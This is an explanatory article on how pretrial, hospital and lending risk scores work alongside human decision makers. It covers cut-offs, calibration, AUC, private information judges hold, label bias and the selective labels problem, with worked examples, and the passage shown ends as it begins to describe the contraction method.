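# Algorithmic Risk Scores and Human Decision Makers in Bail and Medicine: Unobserved Variables and the Final Decision

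## How risk scores enter bail, hospital and lending decisions

A risk score is an algorithm's estimate, based on recorded data, of how likely a person is to have a specified bad outcome. Courts in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. Hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may worsen within a day, and lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will default. In many of these settings, a judge, nurse, physician or loan officer still makes the final decision. That person may reject the algorithm's recommendation and is formally responsible for the outcome. The usual reason for keeping a human decision maker is that they know relevant things the algorithm was not given.

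Courts in the United States routinely use pretrial risk scores. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of counties reported using one. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed a prominent free tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the tool, lists as adopters four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 other counties and cities, three of them with a start date in 2026. New York City has its own tool. The agency that assesses defendants there, CJA (2026), gives judges a recommendation based on the score and the most serious charge at arraignment.

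### Bail and the Public Safety Assessment

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides what will happen to the defendant until trial. The mildest choice is release on own recognizance, a promise to return to court. The judge can also add conditions, such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. The harshest choice is detention without bail, but defendants who cannot pay cash bail also stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

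Bail has two legal purposes, to bring defendants back to court and to protect the community from further crime, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risks to both. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, and courts now run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Its nine inputs are age at arrest and eight facts about the charges and the criminal record. Each answer adds a fixed number of points to the scores for up to three outcomes: failure to appear (a missed hearing after which the court issues a warrant), a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

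The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, a sample form from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, describes an invented 41-year-old arrested in April 2026 and charged with trespass and a first theft. The answers on the form add up as follows under the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

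| Fact | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
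| Missed hearing in past two years | None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Result** | | Score 2 of 6 | Score 3 of 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table. One point for failure to appear becomes a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and three points for new arrest become a score of 3. The violence flag requires four points, and this defendant has one. In Montana, according to the form, these scores correspond to a 90% chance of appearing in court, a 75% chance of no new arrest, and a 96% chance of no violent arrest. The presumptive release condition on the form is the lowest level of pretrial monitoring.

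That last item is a recommendation, and it does not come from the PSA. The PSA assigns points the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn scores into release levels. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix*, scores of 2 and 3 correspond to release on the defendant's own recognizance. If the same defendant had missed one hearing in the past two years, the failure-to-appear score would rise from 2 to 4, and the table's recommendation would be supervision with check-ins at least twice a month.

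Two people with identical scores can receive different recommendations in different places because local policy and law shape the tables that convert scores into recommendations. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* advises that such a table should never include detention, but New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework* (2024) does include it. Under the New Jersey framework, a score of 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended", as does a murder charge regardless of the scores. If the current charge is too minor for detention to be lawful, the framework lowers the recommendation to monitored release. In the table New Orleans uses, the violence flag moves a defendant up one risk level, and the highest level calls for a detention hearing.

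The judge receives the scores and the recommendation with the rest of the file, and may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. The tool is simple, like most of its kind. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on such tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods. They found only one working application of advanced machine learning to crime risk, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

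### Hospital and credit scores

Hospital early-warning scores predict over a shorter period and often use far more data. eCARTv5, for example, uses 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory values, age and nurses' documentation. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it to estimate the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Software recalculates the score whenever a new observation enters the electronic record, and the median hospital stay in their large retrospective test produced 46 such observations. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage chance. In that test, only 9% of scores at 93 or above preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

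A hospital sets the score at which the software alerts staff, such as the nurses of a rapid response team, who come to the bedside when a ward patient is deteriorating. Those clinicians then assess the patient and decide what to do. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) name the Epic Deterioration Index as the most widely available early-warning score in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. At the time of their study, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only two general early-warning scores, neither of them Epic's.

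In lending, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as prevalent in consumer finance. A high credit score conventionally means low risk, the opposite of the PSA. According to McKay, the lending firm may recommend refusing applicants who score below a certain number, and an employee often makes the final decision.

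### Cut-offs and errors

To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone must pick a cut-off above which to act and below which to do nothing. Any cut-off produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the rule flags who would have been fine without intervention. A false negative is a person the rule does not flag but for whom the bad outcome occurs.

The hospital comparison by Edelson and colleagues shows that raising a score's cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more patients. They applied six scores to 362,926 hospital stays. In 16,693 of these, the patient deteriorated, meaning that they died on the ward or went from it to intensive care. One of the six, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), is a points system that staff can work out without a computer. With a cut-off of 5, NEWS would have flagged 115,301 stays, including 14,055 in which the patient deteriorated.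 That leaves 101,246 false alarms and 2,638 missed cases. Raising the cut-off to 7 reduces false alarms to 40,253 but increases missed cases to 5,455, which is about 22 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case.

No amount of data can tell a hospital whether that is a good exchange. It depends on how bad a needless call to the bedside is compared with a missed deterioration. The general rule is short. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, *F* the harm of a false positive and *M* the harm of a false negative, and suppose that acting prevents the outcome. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

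*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A lender who earns $100 on a good loan and loses $900 on a bad one should refuse applicants whose chance of default exceeds 100/1,000, or 10%. Both of the lender's harms are sums of money, but in bail people disagree about the size of *F*, the harm of jailing someone who would have come back to court. In the Boone County figures, 81% of defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 3 are likely to appear, compared with 71% of those with a 4 and 60% of those with a 6, the highest score. Two people who accept these predictions can still disagree about whom to detain. Someone who thinks a missed hearing is four times as bad as a needless detention has a cut-off of 20% and would detain defendants who score 4 or higher. If the other person thinks the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%, and they would detain nobody for risk of missing court, because the risk at the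 highest score is 40%.

The assumption that intervening prevents the outcome is a strong one. Imai and colleagues point out that an ordinary risk score estimates what happens without an intervention, so it gives no information about how the same person would respond to one.

Judges in Kentucky received risk predictions before they received recommendations based on them. McKay reports that under the points system used from March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges saw only the category. In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk and made no recommendation for high risk. The method of prediction stayed the same, but judges were now advised to forgo money bail for a defendant with 13 points and received no recommendation for one with 14.

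### Calibration and AUC

Accuracy, the share of a score's predictions that come true, is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. Patients deteriorated in 4.6% of the hospital stays above, so a forecast that no patient will deteriorate would be right about 95% of the time but miss every patient who did. Researchers mostly rely on two other properties to judge a score.

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among 100 people with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 should have the bad outcome. A score that is calibrated in one place can be miscalibrated in another. A new-arrest score of 3 corresponds to a 75% chance of staying arrest-free in Montana and an 87% chance in Boone County, Missouri, so a Boone County judge who relied on the Montana figure would nearly double the risk. These rates come from people whom judges released, because nobody can observe what a detained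 person would have done. This problem is called selective labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

Most evaluations of risk scores report the AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose five defendants are released. The two who miss court had scores of 5 and 2, and the three who appear had scores of 4, 3 and 1. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The defendant with the 5 outranks all three who appeared, and the defendant with the 2 outranks only one, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the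 AUC depends only on order, halving every estimated probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

Real tools perform about as well as the invented example. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who will fail and one who will not, such a tool ranks the first as riskier about two times in three. Hospital scores did better in a comparison by Edelson and colleagues, with AUCs from 0.757 for the weakest to 0.895 for eCARTv5, though some of the researchers work at AgileMD, the company behind eCARTv5. The same model reached 0.834 in a retrospective test by Churpek and colleagues at 21 hospitals. A tool's AUC therefore depends on the population in which it is measured.

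A judge decides about one defendant at a time rather than ranking a pair, and an AUC of 0.7 doesn't give the probability for that person. The useful figure is the calibrated rate for people with the same score. For pretrial tools, that rate is far from certainty even at the highest and lowest scores. In Boone County, 70% of defendants with the worst new-arrest score are likely to remain arrest-free. If a court jailed 100 of them to prevent new arrests, about 70 would not have been arrested if released, based on these figures. The score separates defendants into groups with different arrest rates, but it doesn't show which people within a group will be arrested.

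Whether that is good enough is disputed. Desmarais and colleagues rated the predictive validity of the six tools good to excellent. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had once promoted such tools, turned against them in 2020 and called their results "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) answered in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the proper benchmark is unaided human judgement, which in a bail hearing usually means a judge reading a file for a few minutes. The argument has force, but it replaces the question of how well the score predicts with the question of whether it predicts better than the judge, and an AUC for the tool alone cannot answer that.

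### What the person knows and three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that keeps these matters apart. Call the outcome *Y*, for example a missed court date. The algorithm predicts *Y* from recorded inputs, *X*, such as age and prior convictions:

algorithm's prediction = *f*(*X*).

The judge has *X* too, but also responds to unobserved variables, *U*, which bear on the outcome and are absent from the algorithm's data, and to noise, meaning cues that sway a decision without predicting anything:

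person's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, noise).

The part of *U* that the judge can see is the judge's private information. The functions *f* and *g* also differ, so a judge and an algorithm with the same facts may weigh them differently. The judge's decision may also reflect aims other than prediction, such as deterrence or retribution.

With these symbols, the dispute over pretrial tools splits into three questions. The first is how close *f*(*X*) comes to *Y*, which validation studies measure. The second is whether *f*(*X*) comes closer to *Y* than the person's own prediction does. A score with a respectable AUC can still be less accurate than a judge if *U* is informative and the judge uses it well. The third is whether the person decides better with the score than without it. An algorithm that predicts better than judges may change nothing if they disregard it, and it may do harm if they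 follow it in just those cases where their own predictions are better.

How much *U* a judge has depends on the court. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research lists what judges typically have besides the PSA: the strength of the evidence, family ties, work, housing, mental health and substance use, the arguments of both sides, and sometimes the victim's views. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge made the first decision without a hearing. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA. A judge with so little to go on has little private information to add, but also fewer chances to be misled by a defendant's appearance or manner. In a live hearing, the judge receives useful information and misleading impressions together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions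 of remorse as an example of *U* and demeanour as an example of noise, and a judge has to tell them apart while watching the same defendant for a few minutes.

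## Why the relevant facts cannot all be given to the algorithm

A judge may know useful facts about a defendant that are missing from the algorithm's inputs. A court could add some of them by asking one more question after the arrest and entering the answer, but others would stay missing however much the court spent on data. Whether a fact can be added depends on why it is missing.

### Why a fact stays out of the data

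Often nobody records the relevant fact. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a short profile of the tool, the PSA requires no interview, so its inputs don't include a sister's promise to drive the defendant to court. A hospital nurse may notice that a talkative patient has gone quiet but chart only a normal pulse and blood pressure. A loan officer may have a view of an applicant's job prospects, but the application form has no box for it.

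Other facts exist only as speech, prose or appearance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm typically has only the structured fields of a health record, while a physician can also examine the patient. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of social workers who screen reports of child abuse and weigh details they hear over the phone. A defence lawyer may explain that the client missed the last hearing because he was in hospital, but the PSA adds the same points as if he had skipped it. A lender may receive a letter saying that a run of late payments dates from a divorce.

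Some facts are also too rare for an algorithm to estimate their effect. Suppose one defendant in 100,000 has a kidney transplant scheduled for the week of the hearing. The 750,000 cases used to develop the PSA would contain seven or eight such people. If four out of eight missed court, the data would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Physicians face the same problem with rare drug reactions, and lenders face it with applicants who are about to receive a large legal settlement.

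Some facts that are common and easy to record still arrive too late for the algorithm to use. After a defendant is scored but before the hearing, an employer may confirm that the defendant still has a job, or a victim may report a new threat. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a physician who has a new electrocardiogram that the model lacks. Hospital software that recalculates its score with every new observation shortens the delay, but someone still has to make the observation and enter it.

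Finally, law or policy may exclude a fact that is easy to record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires courts that use the PSA to answer its nine questions using only specified data and definitions. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) restricts the answers to adult criminal history, so a 19-year-old with a long juvenile record can have the same score as one with none. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) lists housing, employment, mental health and substance abuse among the factors the PSA leaves out, all of which a judge may consider.

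Some facts kept from the algorithm are also off limits to the human decision maker, so they give that person no legitimate advantage over the score. US law forbids lenders to use an applicant's race or religion, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended removing race from the formula that estimates kidney function, and a physician who then adjusted the estimate for race would defeat the purpose.

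Guerdan and colleagues note that people may also be unaware of information that the algorithm uses, because the file is too long to read or because their organisation withholds part of it.

### Aims and stand-in targets

A judge may accept the estimated risk and still have a good reason to override the recommendation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) warn that judges may care about racial inequities, or about violent crime in particular, while the algorithm predicts crime overall. A legitimate aim that the predicted outcome does not capture is called an omitted payoff. For example, a judge might release the only carer of two small children but detain someone else with the same risk. A physician might leave a dying patient on the ward despite a high score because the patient has asked not to go to intensive care.

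Giving the algorithm more inputs does not solve this problem. An algorithm given the fact that a defendant has children could use it only to adjust the estimated chance of a missed hearing. That estimate does not settle how much the children's welfare should count. An omitted payoff changes the harms in the cut-off rule *F* / (*F* + *M*), but not the probability. Suppose a missed hearing (*M*) is four times as bad as a needless detention (*F*), which gives a cut-off of 20%. If detaining a parent does twice the usual harm, the cut-off for that parent rises to 2/6, or about 33%. A judge who releases the parent at a risk of 30% is following the rule correctly, but the release will count as a mistake in an evaluation that measures only missed hearings.

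The predicted outcome is usually a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about, because an algorithm can learn only from outcomes that somebody recorded. Guerdan and colleagues list rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, the cost of care for medical need, and loan default for creditworthiness. Rearrest omits crimes the police never connect to the defendant and includes arrests of innocent people. An illness appears in a hospital's data only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor recognises it and someone enters the right code. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm meant to replace a radiologist. It learns to predict the diagnoses radiologists made in the moment, but its designers want the diagnoses radiologists would make on reflection.

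A person who departs from the score may therefore be predicting the real target better than the algorithm. Researchers cannot determine this from the recorded data, which contain only a stand-in for that target.

### What an unobserved fact could add

How much is private information worth? Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would miss court and 0 otherwise. The best prediction anyone can make from the recorded inputs is E[*Y* | *X*], the share of people with those inputs who would miss. No algorithm restricted to *X* can do better on average, however sophisticated it is. Somebody who also knows *U* can use E[*Y* | *X*, *U*], the share among people who are alike in both respects. If these two figures are the same for everyone, *U* is worthless as a predictor. If they differ, the average squared error of the best prediction falls by

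E[ Var( E[*Y* | *X*, *U*] | *X* ) ].

This quantity is how much risk varies with *U* among people with identical recorded inputs, averaged over all possible inputs. A fact that strongly predicts missed hearings in the whole population adds nothing to this quantity if *X* already contains the same information.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical inputs, and 20% of them would miss court. Of the 500 with stable lodging, 10% would miss court, compared with 30% of the 500 without it. The court will detain 200 people. All 1,000 have the same risk score, so a court that relies on the score alone can only pick at random, and it prevents 200 × 20% = 40 missed court dates. A judge who knows about the lodging can choose all 200 from the group without it and prevent 200 × 30% = 60.

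The score in this example is perfectly calibrated, since the group's actual rate is 20%. Knowing who has lodging reduces the average squared error only from 0.16 to 0.15, or about 6%, yet it lets the judge prevent 50% more missed dates with the same number of detentions. The size of this gain depends on how much the rates in the two halves differ. If they were 19% and 21%, the judge would prevent 42 missed dates instead of 60. The gain also depends on how reliably the judge can tell who has lodging. A judge who is wrong about one person in four in each half would prevent 50, and a judge swayed by something unrelated to risk would prevent 40, the same as with the score alone.

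If the court detains everyone whose risk is above a cut-off, rather than a fixed number of people, knowing who has lodging matters only when it moves someone across the cut-off. With a cut-off of 25%, a court that knows who has lodging would detain the 500 people without it, while a court that does not know would detain nobody. With a cut-off of 40%, both courts would release all 1,000 people.

In real courts, asking about a defendant's life may help less than it does in the example. The Stanford fact sheet quotes a finding that adding variables from interviews did not improve the PSA's predictions for any of its three outcomes. One plausible explanation is that criminal history already reflects much of what the interviews would reveal, because people with unstable lives tend to accumulate missed hearings and convictions. The finding weakens the case for a longer questionnaire. It is weaker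 evidence against having a judge ask where the defendant will sleep tonight and follow up on the answer, because a standard interview question captures less detail than that exchange.

Alur and colleagues tested whether physicians use information that a risk score lacks. They studied emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient, and the hospital could compute the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score, from nine inputs. If physicians admit the sicker patients even among those with identical inputs, they must be using something outside those inputs. The 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. Within these groups, physicians' decisions appeared to track later adverse events, but the groups were so small that the result is only suggestive.

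Grouping patients by their total score instead gave larger groups and clearer results. Physicians' decisions still predicted adverse events at most score levels. But patients with the same total can differ on the nine inputs, so the decisions might be predictive only because physicians weigh those inputs better than the score does.

Alur and colleagues' own method lies between the two. They choose a family of possible models and pool patients whom no model in the family can usefully distinguish. Formally, a set *S* of inputs can be pooled if |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in the family, where α is a small tolerance. When the family was decision trees at most three questions deep, more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles fell into seven groups. Physicians' judgement still added information within these groups, even though the risk scores were highly competitive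 with physicians overall. A person can therefore be no better than the algorithm on average and still have information that would improve it. A more complex family of models might, however, capture some of what the physicians added here.

### Broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. A formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person who learns this will drop the prediction, however good the formula's record. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare.

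The broken-leg example works because the injury is certain and its effect on the evening is nearly certain. Few facts in a bail hearing are as certain or as decisive. In the lodging example, defendants without stable lodging had a 30% risk of missing court, compared with 10% for those with it, so most defendants without it would still appear. Meehl warned that people too often treat ordinary features of a case as decisive exceptions.

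A clinician who spots a real exception can still lose accuracy by reversing the formula too often. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and one case in 100 contains a real broken leg, a fact missing from the formula that makes its prediction wrong. The clinician reverses the formula in ten cases, including that one. That reversal adds one right answer. In the other nine cases, the formula would have been right about 7.2 times and the clinician is right about 1.8 times, a loss of 5.4. Overall, the clinician gets about 4.4 fewer cases right per 100 than the formula would alone.

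Later reviews largely supported Meehl's preference for formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts by judgement, with mechanical prediction, which uses a fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, though in many others the two methods did about equally well. Meehl had already said in 1986, as Alur and colleagues recall, that no other controversy in social science had produced so many studies with such uniform results.

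Comparing a clinician with a formula that has the same facts tests how well people combine *X* but reveals little about *U*. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which bears more directly on *U*. Interviews ought to give people their greatest advantage over a formula, but they can also lead people to mistake a confident manner or a bad first impression for evidence. In these studies, the misleading information seems to have outweighed the useful information.

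### Whether better data would close the gap

People who trust algorithms more than clinicians may reply that the missing facts should be recorded, and they are partly right. A court could ask every defendant about lodging, and software can now read text that only people could use before. In the 2026 study by Imai and colleagues, a language model read arrest affidavits in Utah. One hospital warning system uses the pattern of nurses' charting as a sign of their concern. Both methods give the algorithm some of the information that used to be private.

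Affidavits and clinical notes still depend on what someone chose to record. An affidavit gives the arresting officer's account of an arrest, and even a skilled reader can't learn from it what the defendant would have said in reply. Written records can also reintroduce facts that policy excludes. If a court leaves neighbourhood out of its score but gives the algorithm a police narrative that includes a street name, the narrative reveals the neighbourhood unless someone removes the street name.

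Language models might help with rare facts too. A model trained on ordinary prose has learned that people with broken legs stay at home, so it doesn't need examples from court records. It could adjust a prediction in the right direction, but it would be hard to check whether the adjustment was the right size. Eight past cases are too few to test the new estimate, which is also why the fact was missing from the score.

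When an algorithm predicts a proxy for the real outcome, such as arrest instead of crime, giving it more inputs can make its predictions of the real outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Heavy policing turns more offences into arrests, so the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but the policing makes a new arrest more likely. An algorithm that learns from arrests and is given the neighbourhood will therefore raise the score of the person who is less likely to commit a crime.

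Their theorem gives a condition under which this happens. Let *Y* now be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded stand-in and *Z* a new input, so that the simpler prediction is E[*Y*′ | *X*] and the fuller one is E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]. If the fuller prediction tends to move in the opposite direction from *Y* among people with the same *X*, adding *Z* increases the average squared error for *Y*, even though it improves the prediction of *Y*′. If the stand-in differs from the truth only by independent random error, more information generally improves the prediction of *Y*.

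Nobody can say how often an extra input makes a court's predictions of crime worse, because nobody observes undetected crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from one large US county, using real rearrests but simulated offences. A model with only age and past arrests predicted the simulated offences better than one that also included location when the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age and record. Including location improved the predictions when they assumed that these people offend sufficiently more. The choice of inputs therefore depends on an assumption about crime that a court cannot test with its own data.

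Zanger-Tishler and colleagues have firmer evidence from medicine, because the medical data include a measure of health. Hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes, and often train these algorithms to predict spending. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients, because access to care is unequal. The researchers trained one model on 150 predictors and another on 128 that excluded past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The records were synthetic copies of real ones, made to protect privacy, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of the results. Even the health measure is incomplete, because it counts only diagnosed diseases.

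Better data therefore helps most with ordinary facts that somebody could have recorded in time. It helps much less with facts that are rare or emerge late, and it does not help with aims, because aims are not facts about the outcome.

### Ability to pay in California

A recent ruling on bail requires judges to consider a defendant's ability to pay, which the PSA does not include. In January 2021 Gerald Kowalczyk tried to buy a hamburger at a California fast-food restaurant with six credit cards, three of which other people had lost. A judge set bail at $75,000. Kowalczyk argued that he was too poor to pay and asked for release or lower bail. The court pointed to his 64 prior convictions and his failure to comply with supervision, and denied bail. He later pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour in exchange for time served. That made his petition moot, but the state's supreme court used it to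 decide whether a judge may set bail higher than a defendant can pay.

Chief Justice Guerrero, writing for all seven justices in *In re Kowalczyk* on 30 April 2026, held that bail must generally be an amount "reasonably attainable for the defendant". Before requiring money, a judge must find by clear and convincing evidence that no other condition, such as check-ins or an ankle monitor, would adequately protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. The judge then sets a reasonable amount in light of the charge, the criminal record, the likelihood of appearing, the safety of the public and the victim, and the defendant's income, assets and other resources.

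The opinion does not discuss risk scores, but it shows what a judge who has one would still need to find out. None of the nine factors that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research lists for the PSA concerns money, and adding income as a tenth would not be enough. An algorithm could use income only to refine its estimate of risk, whereas the judge needs it to work out what effect a given bail amount would have. Bail of $75,000 can free one defendant and keep another with exactly the same risk in jail, because only the first can pay it. The judge would have to ask about money even if income did not help predict missed hearings.

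Ability to pay is also hard to put in a database. Defendants who say they cannot pay must give reliable evidence, and bail may be set at an amount that is not easy or convenient for them to find. In a concurring opinion, Justice Groban wrote that courts can usually make a rough estimate and lower the bail later if it proves too high. He also noted that friends, relatives or a bail bond company may put up money that the court did not expect, so ability to pay depends partly on what other people decide to do after the arrest. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that it is still unclear what counts as a reasonably attainable amount and what evidence judges should ask for. Until courts or legislators settle those questions, a clerk recording whether a defendant can pay would have no agreed definition to apply.

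## How past decisions hide the outcomes a score must learn from

When a judge uses an unrecorded fact to decide whom to release, that fact also determines whose court attendance appears in the data. The released defendants are then safer than their records suggest, so an algorithm trained on them will underestimate the risk of the people the judge kept in jail.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave the problem its name. Judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so those cases are not a random sample. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson describe the same problem in lending and medicine. Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and hospitals never learn what a test would have shown in untested patients.

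### How the estimate goes wrong

In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 defendants with identical recorded inputs have stable lodging. Suppose a judge who knows who has lodging releases all 500 of them and 100 of the other 500.

| | With lodging | Without lodging | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court if released | 50 | 150 | 200 (20%) |
| Released | 500 | 100 | 600 |
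| Released and missed court | 50 | 30 | 80 (13.3%) |
| Detained | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Detained, would have missed court | 0 | 120 | 120 (30%) |

The court's database has no column for lodging and no outcome for anyone in the last two rows. It has outcomes for 600 people with the same record, 80 of whom missed court, so an algorithm trained on it predicts 13.3% for everyone with that record, but the true rate is 20%. In symbols, the algorithm estimates E[*Y* | *X*, released], while the court wants E[*Y* | *X*]. The two are equal if, among people with the same *X*, the decision to release is unrelated to whether they would miss court. Statisticians call this condition ignorability, or the absence of unmeasured confounding.

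Even with a million such defendants, the estimate would be 13.3% if the same judge decided their cases. The usual validation test would not reveal the error, because it compares predictions with the outcomes of other released defendants, 13.3% of whom also miss court. The score would look well calibrated until the court used it to release people whom the judge would have detained.

The training data become more misleading as the judge's private information becomes more useful. If the judge knew nothing about lodging and released 300 people from each half, 120 of the 600 would miss court, and the algorithm would learn the correct rate of 20%.

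### How an algorithm can appear to beat the judge

A second group of 1,000 defendants has a different record, and each defendant's true risk of missing court is 16%. The judge has no private information about them and releases 600, of whom 96 miss court. The algorithm learns the correct 16% for this group. But it predicts 13.3% for the first group, so it ranks the first group as safer when it is riskier.

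Suppose the algorithm must release 1,200 of the 2,000 defendants, as the judge did. It releases everyone in the first group and 200 people from the second. To compare the algorithm's decisions with the judge's, a researcher must estimate how the 400 people in the first group whom the judge detained would have behaved if released. The simplest approach is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

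| | Judge | Algorithm, as estimated | Algorithm, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: missed / released | 80 / 600 | 133 / 1,000 | 200 / 1,000 |
| Second group: missed / released | 96 / 600 | 32 / 200 | 32 / 200 |
| **Total missed** | 176 | 165 | 232 |

On paper the algorithm reduces missed court dates by about 6%. In use it would increase them by about 32%.

The missing data affect only one kind of disagreement between an algorithm and a judge. If the algorithm would detain someone the judge released, researchers can look up whether that person returned to court, but if it would release someone the judge detained, there is no outcome to look up. Researchers can therefore check a claim that judges release dangerous people much more easily than a claim that they detain safe ones.

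Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, construct a similar reversal, with judges who detain young men and data that record age but not sex. They doubt that reversals on this scale are common. They prove that the estimates are too low for every group but still rank the groups correctly if judges release everyone below a fixed level of risk and if risk, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with the same variance in every group. A court that wants to detain the riskiest 10% can still use these estimates, because it only needs the order to be right. The two groups above don't meet the condition of equal variance, because lodging divides the first into people at 10% risk and people at 30%, while everyone in the second is at 16%.

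To see how often this matters in practice, Jung and colleagues created artificial outcomes for 165,055 real bail cases, so that they knew what every defendant would do under either decision. They then hid most of the recorded facts and trained one model on released defendants and another on all defendants. The two models produced nearly identical release policies, even when they could use only age. This is reassuring about the facts the researchers hid, such as criminal history, but less so about a defendant's answer to a question in court, which was never in the data and could not be part of the simulation.

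### Comparing lenient and strict judges

One remedy relies on differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see the same mix of defendants, but the lenient judge's cases include outcomes for people whom the strict judge would have detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these additional outcomes in a method called contraction.

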